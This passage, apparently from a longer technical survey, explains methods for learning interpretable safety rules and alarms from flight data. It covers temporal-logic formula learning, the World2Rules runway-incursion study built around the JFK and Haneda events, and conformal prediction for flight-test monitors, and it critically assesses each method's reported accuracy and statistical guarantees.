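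Their method builds a decision tree, a series of yes-no questions. At each step, the algorithm picks the short STL formula that best separates the normal traces from the anomalous ones. It sends the traces that satisfy the formula down one branch and the rest down the other, then repeats this on each branch. In the simpler version, the algorithm fits only three numbers for each question, however large the tree becomes. Finally, it converts the tree into one formula by joining the answers along each path to a "normal" leaf with "and", then joining the paths with "or".

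*A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a population of formulas. The algorithm fits the numbers in each formula and then scores it. To compute the score, it takes the average robustness of the normal traces, subtracts that of the anomalous traces, divides the result by the sum of the two standard deviations, and subtracts a penalty for the formula's length. It keeps the best-scoring half of the formulas and makes new ones by swapping parts between two of them or, less often, by changing one at random, for example by turning "always" into "eventually".

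| Method | Traces used for learning | Traces used to measure error | Error rate on ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, offline | 100 | not stated | 9.5% |
| Kong and colleagues, online | 2,000 | the same 2,000 | 8.85% |
| Bombara and colleagues, simpler tree | four fifths of 2,000 | the remaining fifth, in rotation | 0.4% |
| The tree method, rerun by Nenzi and colleagues | nine tenths of 2,000 | the remaining tenth, in rotation | 1% |
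| Nenzi and colleagues, genetic | nine tenths of 2,000 | the remaining tenth, in rotation | 0% |

The last two methods are almost equally accurate, but their formulas look very different. A tree formula for the ships typically has five or more parts. One of the genetic formulas is "*y* stays above 22.46 until *x* falls to 31.65 or less", with the crossing at some time between 49 and 287. The operator "until" expresses the whole idea of staying clear of the island on the way to port, and Bombara and colleagues' trees don't use it as a building block. But a tree's extra branches can be informative. One of them showed that some of the simulated normal ships stopped just past the passage and never reached the port.

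An error rate of zero means only that the formula separates the three kinds of simulated ship. A ship that loitered in the passage for an hour and then continued to port in time would satisfy the genetic formula, even though a coastguard might find the loitering suspicious.

Medical data proved harder to classify. Nenzi and colleagues used 288 breaths recorded from a patient on a ventilator. Half were ineffective efforts, in which the patient tries to inhale but too weakly to trigger the machine. They cut each recording to about two seconds so that an alarm could sound during the breath. The genetic method misclassified 17% of the shortened breaths and the tree method 23%. The error rates fell to 5% and 7% when the methods used whole breaths rescaled to the same length, but an alarm could then sound only after the breath had ended. The tree formulas for the shortened breaths had around ten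 parts, and Nenzi and colleagues considered them hard to interpret.

Neither group tested its method with wrong labels, although the designs give some protection. Bombara and colleagues' simpler tree stops splitting a branch when more than 97.5% of its traces belong to one class or the tree reaches a set depth. If 2 of the 100 traces in a branch have the wrong label, the algorithm can leave them there instead of adding a question to separate them. But it weights traces by their robustness when it chooses each question, so a mislabelled trace with a large margin can still distort the choice. In the genetic method, a few wrong labels barely change the average robustness of a large class, and the penalty on length discourages adding clauses to fit individual traces.

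These safeguards help only with scattered mistakes. Both methods will reproduce a systematic mistake, such as labelling unstable approaches as normal because they ended without incident.

### TempAD at LaGuardia

Researchers at Purdue University developed TempAD, a method that adapts temporal-logic learning to real air traffic. They used unlabelled surveillance tracks of 9,634 arrivals at New York's LaGuardia Airport over 19 days in April 2016, which record each aircraft's position, altitude and speed.

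According to the project page *NASA Big Data Analytics*, TempAD first groups similar arrivals by density, much as ClusterAD does, because one airport has several normal arrival patterns. For each group, it finds the structure of a formula by fitting a piecewise curve, then fits the numbers in the formula with a method similar to the one-class support vector machine in MKAD. This gives separate bounds on horizontal position, altitude and speed.

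Deshmukh, Sun and Hwang (2019), in *Data-Driven Precursor Detection Algorithm for Terminal Airspace Operations*, give the horizontal formula for arrivals to runway 22. It applies an "always" operator to two linear conditions on longitude and latitude, which together require the aircraft to stay between two straight lines on the map throughout the last 20 nautical miles before touchdown. A controller can draw these lines on a chart and see whether they make sense. However, the lines mark where aircraft usually fly, so an aircraft that a controller has sent around a thunderstorm may break the rule even though it is flying as instructed.

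A flight's robustness serves as its anomaly score during the approach. In one example on the project page, the scores for position, altitude and speed were all positive until the aircraft sank below the lower altitude bound. The crew began a go-around 68 seconds later. Basora and colleagues report that TempAD also picked out arrivals with too much energy and arrivals above or below the recommended glide path. The dissertation *Data-Driven Anomaly and Precursor Detection in Metroplex Airspace Operations* extends the work to arrivals and departures at LaGuardia, John F. Kennedy and Newark.

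Deshmukh and colleagues then tried to predict go-arounds. They used TempAD's own output to label the flights and learned a second rule from the earlier part of each track. They tried several quantities and kept the one with the highest F1 score:

(vertical speed / altitude) × (ground speed² / g)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The learned rule requires this quantity to stay below 37 for the first 55 time steps, and the go-around shows up in the last five. The rule caught 35 of the 48 go-arounds and raised 5 false alarms among 9,586 other flights, so recall was 72.9% and precision 87.5%. The average warning was 7 seconds, about as long as the engines need to reach full power.

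The rule is readable, so anyone can check whether it makes physical sense. By the usual convention, vertical speed is negative in a descent. The whole quantity is then negative too, so only a climbing aircraft can reach 37. If Deshmukh and colleagues followed that convention, the rule detects the first seconds of the go-around rather than a cause of it, which would also explain why the warning is so short.

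A neural network did better, detecting 41 of the 48 go-arounds with 5 false alarms and an average warning time of 11 seconds. However, it had an extra input, the distance to the aircraft ahead, and it does not produce a short formula that people can inspect. In a separate test on 36,243 arrivals, the network predicted 714 of 909 S-turns, in which an aircraft weaves to lengthen its path, with 97 false alarms.

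These figures measure how well one learned model predicts the output of another, not whether the alarms would make landings safer. The test counts an alarm as false if the crew went on to land, so some of those five alarms may have correctly flagged unstable approaches that the crew should have abandoned.

### Learning from normal examples alone

The training data may contain no anomalies, labelled or unlabelled. A formula that allows any behaviour then always fits, and selecting formulas by robustness worsens the problem because more permissive rules score higher. If the highest speed in the data is 48, a limit of 50 has a margin of 2 and a limit of 500 has a margin of 452.

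E. Mark Gold analysed a general form of this problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In one of Gold's settings, a learner sees allowed examples one at a time, with every allowed example eventually appearing, and guesses the rule after each. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right rule. Gold proved that if the possible rules include every finite set of examples and at least one infinite set, no learner can succeed on all of them.

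A simpler collection of rules makes the reason easier to see. Suppose speeds are whole numbers and the possible rules are "no more than *c*", for every *c*, and "any speed". A successful learner that sees only speeds up to 10 must eventually settle on "no more than 10". If we then show it an 11 and keep to speeds up to 11, it must eventually settle on "no more than 11". We can then show it a 12, and so on. Every speed eventually appears, so the right answer is "any speed", but the learner never stops changing its answer.

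Learning from normal examples can still succeed in some cases, despite the theorem. If "any speed" is not on the list of possible rules, the learner succeeds by naming the highest speed seen so far. Some learner also succeeds whenever the list is finite. Unsafe examples help too, because the learner can answer "any speed" until it sees a speed labelled unsafe, and from then on name the highest normal speed. An airline also doesn't need the exact rule, since one that is right for almost every future flight would be good enough.

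In Gold's setting, the learner eventually sees every positive example, but crews never fly at every safe speed. An upper limit learned from their flights therefore approaches the fastest speed they choose to fly, which may be well below the fastest safe speed. More data from the same crews would not reveal the difference.

A learner with only normal examples therefore needs another way to reject permissive rules. TeLEx, a tool by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2019), replaces robustness with a tightness score, which is highest when the examples satisfy the formula by a small margin. The score falls towards zero as the margin grows and becomes strongly negative if an example violates the formula. If the top speed in the examples were 48, TeLEx would choose a limit just above 48. The score also favours long windows for "always" and short ones for "eventually", because both make a formula harder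 to satisfy. It changes smoothly with the numbers in the formula, so TeLEx can use fast gradient-based optimisation. Engineers can supply the structure of the formula, or TeLEx can build one from simpler parts.

Choosing the tightest formula makes sense if the examples come close to the true limit. If they don't, the rule will forbid safe behaviour that the examples don't include. TeLEx also assumes that every example is normal, because the formula must accept all of them. One reckless landing at 40 knots above VREF would raise the learned limit to at least 40. Jones and colleagues' unsupervised method could exclude that landing as an outlier, but it could also exclude a safe landing in rare weather.

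### Adding a statistical guarantee

A tight formula comes with no estimate of how often it will be wrong. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds one using conformal prediction, which the section on flight-test alarms explains. For each new trace, the method returns a set of labels, which may contain "desired", "undesired" or both. The user chooses an error level α, and the method uses held-out labelled traces to ensure that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α.

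Researchers usually apply conformal prediction after training. Li and colleagues build a smooth version of it into the training of a neural network that learns STL formulas, so the network also learns to avoid uncertain cases. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to put a block in a basket in one task, and block A and then block B in the basket in the other. Each task had 2,000 labelled traces, with 60% used for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.

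| Training method | Error rate, one block | Error rate, two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Same network without conformal training | 1.25% | 5.38% |
| Earlier conformal training, best setting | 0.75% | 2.35% |
| Li and colleagues | 0.50% | 2.18% |

With 400 test traces per task, the top and bottom rows differ by only about three traces on one block, and the two conformal methods differ by one. The practical advantage over the earlier conformal method is that users don't have to retrain for each α. The method could also assign a single label at strict error levels, down to an α of 0.5% for one block and 1% for two.

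For one block, the learned formula requires the block to be inside a rectangle at the end of the run. For two blocks, the formula requires block A to be inside a rectangle from step 24 to step 38 and doesn't mention block B. Li and colleagues consider this a sensible simplification, because the position of A was enough to classify the traces accurately. But the formula is wrong as a specification of the task, because a robot that left block B on the table would satisfy it. The rectangles also have fixed coordinates, so the formulas would fail if someone moved the basket.

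Moving the basket would also void the statistical guarantee, which requires new traces to come from the same conditions as the calibration traces. Even in the same conditions, the guarantee covers all traces together, not failures specifically, so a monitor could meet it and still miss every failure if failures are rare enough.

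## Runway-incursion rules from incident reports and routine traffic

TempAD's formulas limit the position, altitude and speed of one aircraft at a time, but danger on the ground often depends on what two aircraft are doing on the same runway. A jet taxiing across a runway at 15 knots is normal, but it becomes dangerous if another jet starts its takeoff there. Aviation authorities define a runway incursion as the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway's protected area. *World2Rules*, published by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, learns rules about incursions from incident reports and recordings of routine traffic.

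### JFK and Haneda

On the evening of 13 January 2023, an American Airlines Boeing 777 was taxiing to runway 4L at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport (JFK). The captain missed a turn, followed a familiar route instead and crossed runway 4L, where a Delta Boeing 737 had just begun its takeoff. The times below come from the NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff* (2024).

| Time (pm) | American 777 | Delta 737 |
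|---|---|---|
| 8:44:30 | turns onto the taxiway that crosses 4L | begins its takeoff |
| 8:44:40 | nose passes the hold line | 47 knots, 3,900 feet from the crossing |
| 8:44:47 | | controller cancels the takeoff |
| 8:44:50 | nose enters the runway | 94 knots, 2,700 feet from the crossing |
| 8:44:53 | nose passes over the centreline | top speed of 105 knots, 2,300 feet from the crossing |
| 8:45:02 | clear of the runway | 49 knots, 1,000 feet from the 777 |
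| 8:45:23 | | stops 500 feet from the crossing |

Nobody was hurt. An automatic alarm in the tower alerted the controller, and the NTSB thinks the alarm and the controller's quick response probably prevented an accident.

At Tokyo's Haneda Airport on 2 January 2024, a similar alarm did not prevent a collision. A controller told the crew of a Coast Guard aircraft to taxi to a holding point beside runway 34R. The crew read the instruction back correctly, but the captain remembered being cleared to line up on the runway. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), the aircraft passed the holding position at 5:46:13 pm and lined up on the centreline 33 seconds later. An Airbus A350 hit the Coast Guard aircraft while landing at 5:47:27. Five of the six people in the Coast Guard aircraft died, and all 379 people in the airliner escaped.

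### Searching for a rule that fits

Inductive logic programming is a way of learning logical rules from facts and examples. The learner receives background facts, a set of examples that the rules must flag and a set that they must not flag. Take Haneda as the unsafe case, with two background facts:

- The Coast Guard aircraft is holding on runway 34R.
- The airliner is landing on runway 34R.

The unsafe example is "the Coast Guard aircraft and the airliner are in conflict". For the normal case, suppose aircraft C is holding short of another runway (waiting at the line before it) while aircraft D lands on it. The normal example is the statement "C and D are in conflict", which the rules must not imply.

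With *B* for the background facts and *H* for the learned rules, the learner looks for an *H* that satisfies two conditions:

- *B* and *H* together entail every unsafe example.
- *B* and *H* together entail no normal example.

A rule entails a statement if the statement follows from it by logic alone. The rule "two aircraft are in conflict if one of them is landing" entails the Haneda conflict, but it is too general because it also entails a conflict between C and D. The rule "two aircraft are in conflict if one is crossing the runway on which the other is landing" entails neither conflict. The rule "two aircraft are in conflict if one is holding on the runway on which the other is landing" correctly entails the Haneda conflict but not a conflict between C and D.

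The Carnegie Mellon researchers use an existing program, Popper, which learns from failed candidate rules. If a candidate flags a normal example, Popper also rules out every more general version, because each would flag the same example. If a candidate misses an unsafe example, Popper rules out the more specific versions. Popper can therefore search a large hypothesis space without testing every rule.

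Two cases are far too few to determine the rule. "One aircraft is holding on any runway while the other is landing on any runway" fits them equally well, but would raise false alarms about aircraft on separate parallel runways. To exclude this rule, the learner needs a normal example of such traffic, just as it needed landings between 12 and 24 knots to narrow down the speed limit.

### Turning a report and an airport scene into facts

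Incident reports are prose and airport recordings are tracks on a map, so both must be converted before Popper can use them. The unsafe examples come from crash and incident reports in ASIAS, the US data-sharing programme. Software first adds the numbers, layout and orientation of the airport's runways to each report. A large language model then identifies the aircraft, vehicles and runways and the relations between them, and writes these as logical facts. It also writes the examples and a file that defines the hypothesis space. It may use only predicates from a list that experts fixed in advance.

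The normal examples come from routine movements in the university's Amelia recordings. Software draws the tracks over an image of the airport with hand-labelled runways. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then produces the same kinds of file from this picture. The report and the routine scene need not come from the same airport or year.

Both models can make mistakes. For example, if a report on Haneda mentions an instruction to go to the holding point, the language model might wrongly record that the Coast Guard aircraft was holding short of runway 34R. The four checks that follow are meant to keep such mistakes out of the rules.

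The software checks that each set of facts the model extracts is well formed and makes sense. If a set fails, the model tries again, and after three failed attempts the software discards the report or scene. A false fact, such as "holding short of runway 34R", could still pass because it is well formed and plausible.

The software pairs each report with one routine scene and runs Popper on that pair alone. In the mistaken version of the Haneda report, one aircraft holds short of a runway while another lands on it, and C and D do the same in the routine scene. If the facts don't otherwise distinguish the two cases, no rule can flag only one of them, so the software discards the pair. But if the routine scene had shown only two aircraft on taxiways, Popper would have found a rule, and the software would have kept the mistaken version.

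**Aggregation.** The software adds the surviving pairs one at a time, in the chronological order of the reports. After each addition, Popper learns a new set of rules from the new pair and all the examples already accepted. If the rules classify all these examples correctly, the pair stays. Otherwise the software removes examples from the new pair until Popper finds rules that do, or discards the whole pair. If it discards too large a share of the pairs, it starts again in a random order, up to a fixed number of attempts. This step would probably reject the false Haneda fact if the accepted examples already included a normal landing with another aircraft holding short.

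**Pruning.** The support of a rule is the number of accepted unsafe examples that it entails on its own. The software deletes any rule whose support is less than 20% of the best rule's. For example, if the best rule has a support of 100, the software deletes every rule with a support below 20.

Pruning removes rules that fit a few extraction errors, but it also removes rules that fit a rare kind of accident. Because the cutoff is relative, a rule that covers 20 real incidents could fall below it if the researchers collected many more reports of the most common kind of incursion. The cutoff also doesn't account for severity.

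### What the theorem guarantees

*World2Rules* includes a correctness theorem about the rules before pruning and the examples that the software accepted during aggregation. If no individual rule entails an accepted normal example, the rules together entail every accepted unsafe example and no accepted normal one.

The software keeps a pair only if Popper finds rules that classify all the accepted examples correctly, which proves that the rules are correct on those examples when aggregation ends.

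Only half of this guarantee holds after pruning. The final rules still flag no accepted normal example, because deleting a rule can't introduce a new conflict. But they may miss some accepted unsafe examples if only the deleted rules covered them.

The theorem guarantees only that the rules are correct with respect to the data the software kept. It doesn't cover discarded reports, new flights or the truth of the extracted facts. If a model recorded the wrong runway and the pair was kept, the rules are "correct" with respect to the wrong runway. Whether the rules work on other incidents has to be tested.

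### Reports that contradict earlier ones

The aggregation step treats the pairs already accepted as more reliable than the next one. The researchers chose chronological order to reflect how safety knowledge accumulates, but an older report isn't more likely to be accurate. If the software accepts a mistaken report early, that report can cause it to reject correct ones later.

The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the largest collection of reports and scenes that are consistent with each other, although the researchers describe its result that way. Suppose report 1 conflicts with reports 2 and 3, which are consistent with each other. If the software processes them in chronological order, it keeps report 1 and discards the other two. A random order might keep more, but the software tries one only if it has discarded too many pairs, and it doesn't try every order.

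The software drops one of two contradictory examples, and the loss is more serious when both records are true. For example, an incident report might describe an aircraft that crossed a runway three seconds before another landed, while a routine scene shows an aircraft crossing a minute before a landing. If the facts in both cases are "one aircraft is crossing" and "the other is landing on the same runway", no rule can separate them. The contradiction is a sign that the predicates omit something important, here the time between the two events. Dropping the unsafe example may make the rules miss similar incidents, and dropping the normal one may cause false alarms about ordinary crossings.

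Discarding data still seems worthwhile here. When the researchers ran Popper once on all the extracted data, without the second and third checks, the resulting rules caught far fewer incursions in the test described below. But *World2Rules* doesn't report how many of its 300 reports were kept, or how many of the rejected ones contained extraction errors. Experts could find these errors by reading the rejected pairs, and any pairs in which both records were accurate would show what the vocabulary lacks.

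### A landing seven miles away

The final set has 15 rules, of which the paper prints three. With shorter names, the first is

conflict(A, B) if landing(B, R) and same(R, S) and holding(A, S)

A and B are aircraft, and R and S are runway names. The two aircraft are in conflict if B is landing on the same runway that A is holding on. The middle condition is useful because a runway has a different name in each direction. For example, Haneda's 34R is also 16L. The paper's name for the conflict predicate is "collision", but the predicate also covers potential collisions and losses of safe separation.

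This rule describes the Haneda accident exactly, but it could also have triggered an alarm if everything had gone to plan. The controller intended the Coast Guard aircraft to enter the runway after the airliner had landed and to take off before the next arrival, which was about seven nautical miles behind the airliner, or just over two and a half minutes at its assigned speed of 160 knots. If an aircraft counts as "landing" throughout its final approach, the planned takeoff breaks the rule as soon as the Coast Guard aircraft stops on the runway. Counting it as "landing" only from touchdown avoids this false alarm, but the warning then comes too late for a go-around.

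So the timing of the alarm depends on the definition of "landing", which people supply to the learner. Haneda's own warning system, for example, turns the runway yellow on the controllers' screens if another aircraft is past the holding position when an arrival is 48 seconds or less from the start of the runway.

Timing also mattered at JFK. In the ten seconds before the 777 entered the runway, the 737 accelerated from 47 to 94 knots. If it had kept accelerating at that rate, it would have reached the crossing about 13 seconds later, roughly one second after the 777 left the runway. A rule against crossing a runway while another aircraft is taking off would flag this, but it would also flag a crossing behind the 737 while the 737 was still on its takeoff run.

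JFK has red lights in the taxiways for this case. They come on when a departing aircraft reaches about 30 knots with strong acceleration, or about 50 knots without it. They go out two or three seconds before the departing aircraft reaches the crossing, so that controllers can move the next aircraft without delay. On the night of the incident, they came on just as the nose of the 777 was passing the hold line, too late for the crew to stop in a safe place. The NTSB asked the FAA to review these activation rules. Because the rules use explicit speeds, engineers can find and adjust a threshold that is wrong.

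The Carnegie Mellon researchers acknowledge that their rules describe a single moment. They want to add time to the rules and also intend to use them with forecasts. The university's article *World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior and Explains Potential Risks* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a larger system that would apply the rules to the predicted paths of aircraft and explain which rule a future position would break. At JFK, the 777 turned towards the runway 17 seconds before the controller cancelled the takeoff, so a good forecast could have given an earlier warning. However, an aircraft that is going to stop at the hold line makes the same turn, so the forecast would have to predict, without help from the logical rule, that the 777 wouldn't stop.

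### The test on 38 scenarios

The researchers tested the rules on 38 runway-incursion scenarios held out from training. Twenty-eight were real events, including the one at JFK, and the researchers constructed the other 10 to represent common and dangerous patterns. Together the scenarios contain 44 unsafe examples and 44 normal ones.

The table includes a monitor that always raises an alarm, for comparison. The counts follow from the published percentages.

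| Source of the rules | Unsafe examples caught, of 44 | False alarms, of 44 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 300 reports | 39 | 0 | 94.0% |
| Full method, 10 reports | 16 | 1 | 52.5% |
| Popper run once, 300 reports | 15 | 0 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o, 300 reports | – | – | 70.4% |
| Alarm every time | 44 | 44 | 66.7% |

Recall rose from 36.4% with 10 reports to 88.6% with 300. With 10 reports, the full method did about as well as a single run of Popper with 300, so the filtering matters a great deal. The always-on alarm is useless in practice, but it has a higher F1 score than the single run, which raised no false alarms, because F1 on a balanced test favours monitors that raise alarms freely.

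The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative about the value of logic. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and is much weaker than current models, and it wrote its rules from the incident reports alone. The comparison doesn't show how a current model would do if it also had the routine traffic, or if it could test its rules on the examples and revise them.

The recall figure is uncertain because it comes from only 44 unsafe examples, of which the monitor caught 39. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 96%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from one in 26 to one in four. The interval excludes recalls that would make this result implausible. A monitor with a true recall of 75.4% would catch 39 or more of the 44 only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 96.2% would catch 39 or fewer just as rarely.

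If the true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms in 44 normal examples is (1 − *p*)⁴⁴, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 8.0%. A result of no false alarms is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to 8%.

These intervals assume that the examples are independent and resemble the cases the monitor would handle in service, but neither assumption is quite right. The 88 examples come from only 38 scenarios, so some share an airport, a layout and a set of aircraft. The constructed scenarios may also be easier than real events, because the researchers designed them around well-known patterns. If each constructed scenario supplied one unsafe example and all five misses were in real events, recall on the real events would be 29 out of 34, or 85%.

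People also wrote all the facts in the test by hand, so the result measures how well the rules work when every fact is right. A monitor at an airport would have to determine from surveillance data whether an aircraft was crossing a runway or holding short of it, and some of its mistakes would cause missed incursions or false alarms.

Half of the examples are unsafe, but serious incursions are rare in real traffic. According to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, the FAA counted nine in the two most serious categories in fiscal 2024. A 44% rise would mean 13 in 2025 across the whole United States. Haneda alone handled 1,345 aircraft on the day before its accident. If a monitor there checked one normal pair of aircraft for every aircraft handled, a false alarm rate of 8% would produce about 108 false alarms a day, and even 1% would produce 13. Almost every alarm would be false,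 as with the rare unsafe flights in the opening section.

Haneda's controllers already had this problem. Their system displayed a warning seven seconds after the Coast Guard aircraft passed the holding position and kept it up for more than a minute, until just after the collision. The Japan Transport Safety Board asked three controllers about the warning, and none remembered seeing it. They distrusted the system because it often gave false warnings. The warning also made no sound, and the tower had no procedure or training for responding to it. Airways reports that the board's second interim report, in December 2025, again found gaps in training and procedures. Japan has since strengthened the alerts at eight major airports, according to its paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

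A readable rule might reduce the distrust, because the controller would see a reason for the alarm, such as "this aircraft is holding where that one is landing". The researchers haven't tested whether controllers respond better to alarms with reasons. If the reason is often an aircraft seven miles away, controllers may learn to ignore the reasons too.

### Ten predicates and a new airport

The vocabulary has 13 predicates. Three only define the target and label the examples, and the other ten describe the airport. Seven of those ten describe an aircraft as landing, taking off, crossing a runway, holding on a runway, holding short of a runway, in a runway's extended area or on a taxiway. The remaining three describe two runways as the same, parallel or intersecting.

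Rules built from these predicates cannot refer to speed, distance, weather or a controller's instructions, although the events at JFK and Haneda both began when a crew deviated from those instructions. The taxiway predicate also doesn't record which taxiway the aircraft is on. At JFK, the crew's first visible error was to pass taxiway K and turn onto taxiway J, but the learner cannot distinguish between the two taxiways.

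A different approach, by Pang, Kendall and colleagues, includes some of what is missing. They use a language model to extract information from the radio exchanges between pilots and controllers, then estimate the risk of collision from a map of the taxiways and the typical spread of taxi speeds. Haneda is one of their two case studies. Their output is a probability rather than a rule, so it could vary with the time between two aircraft, but a controller would find it harder to check the reasoning behind it.

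To check that the small vocabulary of predicates could express every scenario, the researchers used it to write their own set of rules, which classified all 88 examples correctly. The test therefore contained no incursion outside the vocabulary, so the 88.6% recall applies only to hazards that the experts had already provided for.

If ten predicates are enough, learning may not be needed, because an expert might write good rules without any reports. The handwritten rules can't be compared fairly with the learned ones, because the researchers wrote them to fit the test scenarios. A fairer comparison would have controllers write rules before seeing the test, then compare their recall with the learned rules' 39 out of 44. Learning would be easier to justify with a much larger vocabulary, where people are more likely to overlook a combination, although the researchers warn that Popper's search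 would also become harder.

The rules are fairly easy to use at a new airport in one respect, because they contain variables instead of names. A rule learned from an incident at JFK applies to any runway anywhere. This matters because few airports have enough incidents of their own. Airways reports only 33 incursions in all of Japan over 15 years, and the method caught barely a third of the unsafe examples with only ten reports.

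The airport would still have to label its runways and record which of them intersect or run parallel. Software must then turn each aircraft's track into predicates, which requires the exact position of every hold line and a decision about when a landing begins. Local procedures also affect how often alarms occur. The Japan Transport Safety Board notes that Haneda's system can warn when two aircraft overlap on a runway in a way that normal procedure allows. Where controllers routinely fit departures between closely spaced arrivals, a rule that does not include time could raise many more alarms than at a quieter airport.

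*World2Rules* doesn't compare airports that contributed training data with airports that didn't, so its results don't show how well the rules would work at a new airport. A new airport could measure the false alarm rate from its own routine traffic, which is plentiful. About 3,700 independent normal scenes without an alarm would lower the upper end of the confidence interval from 8% to 0.1%, and an airport as busy as Haneda handles that many aircraft in three days. Measuring recall in the same way would require waiting for incursions.

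Later work by the same group supplies some of the missing pieces. In a master's thesis that includes the rule-learning method, Wang (2026) matches aircraft tracks to a graph of each airport's runways and taxiways, then uses the graph to find points where two routes could conflict and estimate when each aircraft will reach them. With a predicate such as "both aircraft will reach this point within ten seconds of each other", a learner could distinguish the 777's crossing at JFK from one made safely behind a departing aircraft.

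## Flight-test alarms with a chosen miss rate

The Carnegie Mellon researchers could measure the recall of their runway rules only after learning them. With conformal prediction, the user first chooses a miss rate, such as 10%, and the method then finds an alarm threshold that meets it. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to warn test pilots.

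### A warning a quarter of a second ahead

Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres on aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only roughly, partly to measure it. In the study's manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The run is unsafe if the sideways (lateral) acceleration reaches 0.5 g in either direction, and the monitor must raise its alarm at least 0.25 seconds before that. People need about 0.2 seconds to react even to a simple signal, so the minimum warning would leave the aircraft very little time to respond.

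People set the 0.5 g limit, and the monitor learns which earlier readings lead to a violation. That depends on parameters such as how sharply the aircraft turns for a given rudder angle. Nobody knows these parameters exactly for a new aircraft, so Feldman and colleagues simulate the manoeuvre repeatedly, picking parameters at random from a plausible range for each run. They continue until 50 runs have become unsafe, and use the other runs as normal examples.

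The monitor first predicts what its readings will be 0.25 seconds later. It receives six readings every 0.05 seconds: the angle at which the aircraft is slipping sideways, its roll rate, its yaw rate, its lateral acceleration, and the positions of the ailerons and rudder. A linear formula computes the prediction from the last three sets of readings, 18 numbers in all. Three sets show how fast each quantity is changing, which also gives some information about the unknown parameters. The researchers fit the formula to the normal runs by least squares.

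The monitor then compares the prediction with the examples. For each unsafe run, the researchers take the readings from 0.25 seconds before the violation and store the prediction that the formula makes from them. They do the same for many moments in the normal runs. The score of a new prediction is

(distance to the nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to the nearest normal example)²

A low score means the prediction looks more like the unsafe examples. In an invented case that uses only lateral acceleration, the nearest unsafe example is at 0.48 g and the nearest normal one is at 0.40 g. A prediction of 0.46 g scores 0.02² − 0.06² = −0.0032, and a prediction of 0.42 g scores +0.0032. The real score adds up differences across all six quantities, which are a mix of angles, rates and accelerations, so the choice of units affects which example is nearest.

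### Why the threshold is the 46th smallest score

The last step, conformal calibration, sets how low a score must be to trigger the alarm. The researchers score each of the 50 unsafe examples against the other 49 and the normal examples, then sort the 50 scores from lowest to highest.

If a 51st unsafe run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 51 scores, so the chance that it is no higher than the *k*th smallest of the 50 stored scores is *k*/51. For a miss rate of at most 10%, this chance must be at least 90%, so *k* must be at least 0.9 × 51 = 45.9. The threshold is the 46th smallest stored score, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current score is at or below it. The chance of missing the new run is at most 5/51, or 9.8%.

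This argument has a small gap because it treats all 51 runs alike, while each stored score compares one of the 50 runs with only the other 49 and leaves out the new one. Including the new run could lower some stored scores, by bringing the nearest unsafe example closer, but could not raise any. The threshold in use is therefore at least as high as the one the argument needs, and the monitor raises alarms at least as often as it would with that one. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) proved this in earlier work on quadcopters, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. Their result allows the same unsafe runs to serve as both comparison examples and calibration data. The more common method, split conformal prediction, sets some runs aside for calibration alone.

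The number of unsafe runs limits how low the miss rate can go. With 50 unsafe runs, the threshold for a miss rate of 1/51, about 2%, is the highest of the 50 scores. Under the formula, the threshold for any lower rate would be the 51st smallest score, which doesn't exist. A new unsafe run has a one-in-51 chance of scoring above all 50, by an unknown amount, so only a monitor that always raises an alarm could guarantee a lower miss rate. Guaranteeing 1% requires 99 unsafe runs, and 0.1% requires 999. A simulator can produce that many, but few airlines will ever have records of 999 real accidents.

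In the opening section, reasoning about ranks gave the false alarm rate of a limit learned from normal landings. Here the examples are unsafe, so the same reasoning gives the miss rate.

### Exchangeability

The argument's only assumption about the data is that the 51 unsafe runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent runs from the same distribution are exchangeable, but successive readings from a single flight are not, because each depends on the one before, as Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) point out in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*.

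Feldman and colleagues avoid that problem by taking a single moment from each unsafe run. The monitor checks every moment in flight, but this can't raise the miss rate. It misses a run only if it stays silent at every moment up to 0.25 seconds before the violation, which can't be more likely than staying silent at the last of those moments.

The method does not require a good predictor or score. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), conformal prediction needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the distribution of the data. With a useless score, the monitor would still achieve the chosen miss rate, but only by raising an alarm in nearly every run.

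### What a 10% miss rate covers

The guarantee therefore sets no limit on false alarms. If the monitor could not distinguish normal runs from unsafe ones, it would have to raise an alarm in at least 90% of normal runs to catch 90% of unsafe ones. Because the calibration uses only unsafe runs, the guarantee applies specifically to failures, unlike Li and colleagues' guarantee for temporal-logic formulas.

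The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 50 unsafe runs the simulator could have produced. An engineer has only one such set, and the miss rate it gives may be higher. If the 50 runs were used only for calibration, as in the split method, nine sets in ten would give a true miss rate between about 4% and 17%. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) shows that full conformal prediction, the kind that reuses its data, can be much worse. It constructs a learning algorithm for which, given enough data, about one data set in ten leads to almost constant misses and the rest to almost none, which still averages 10%.

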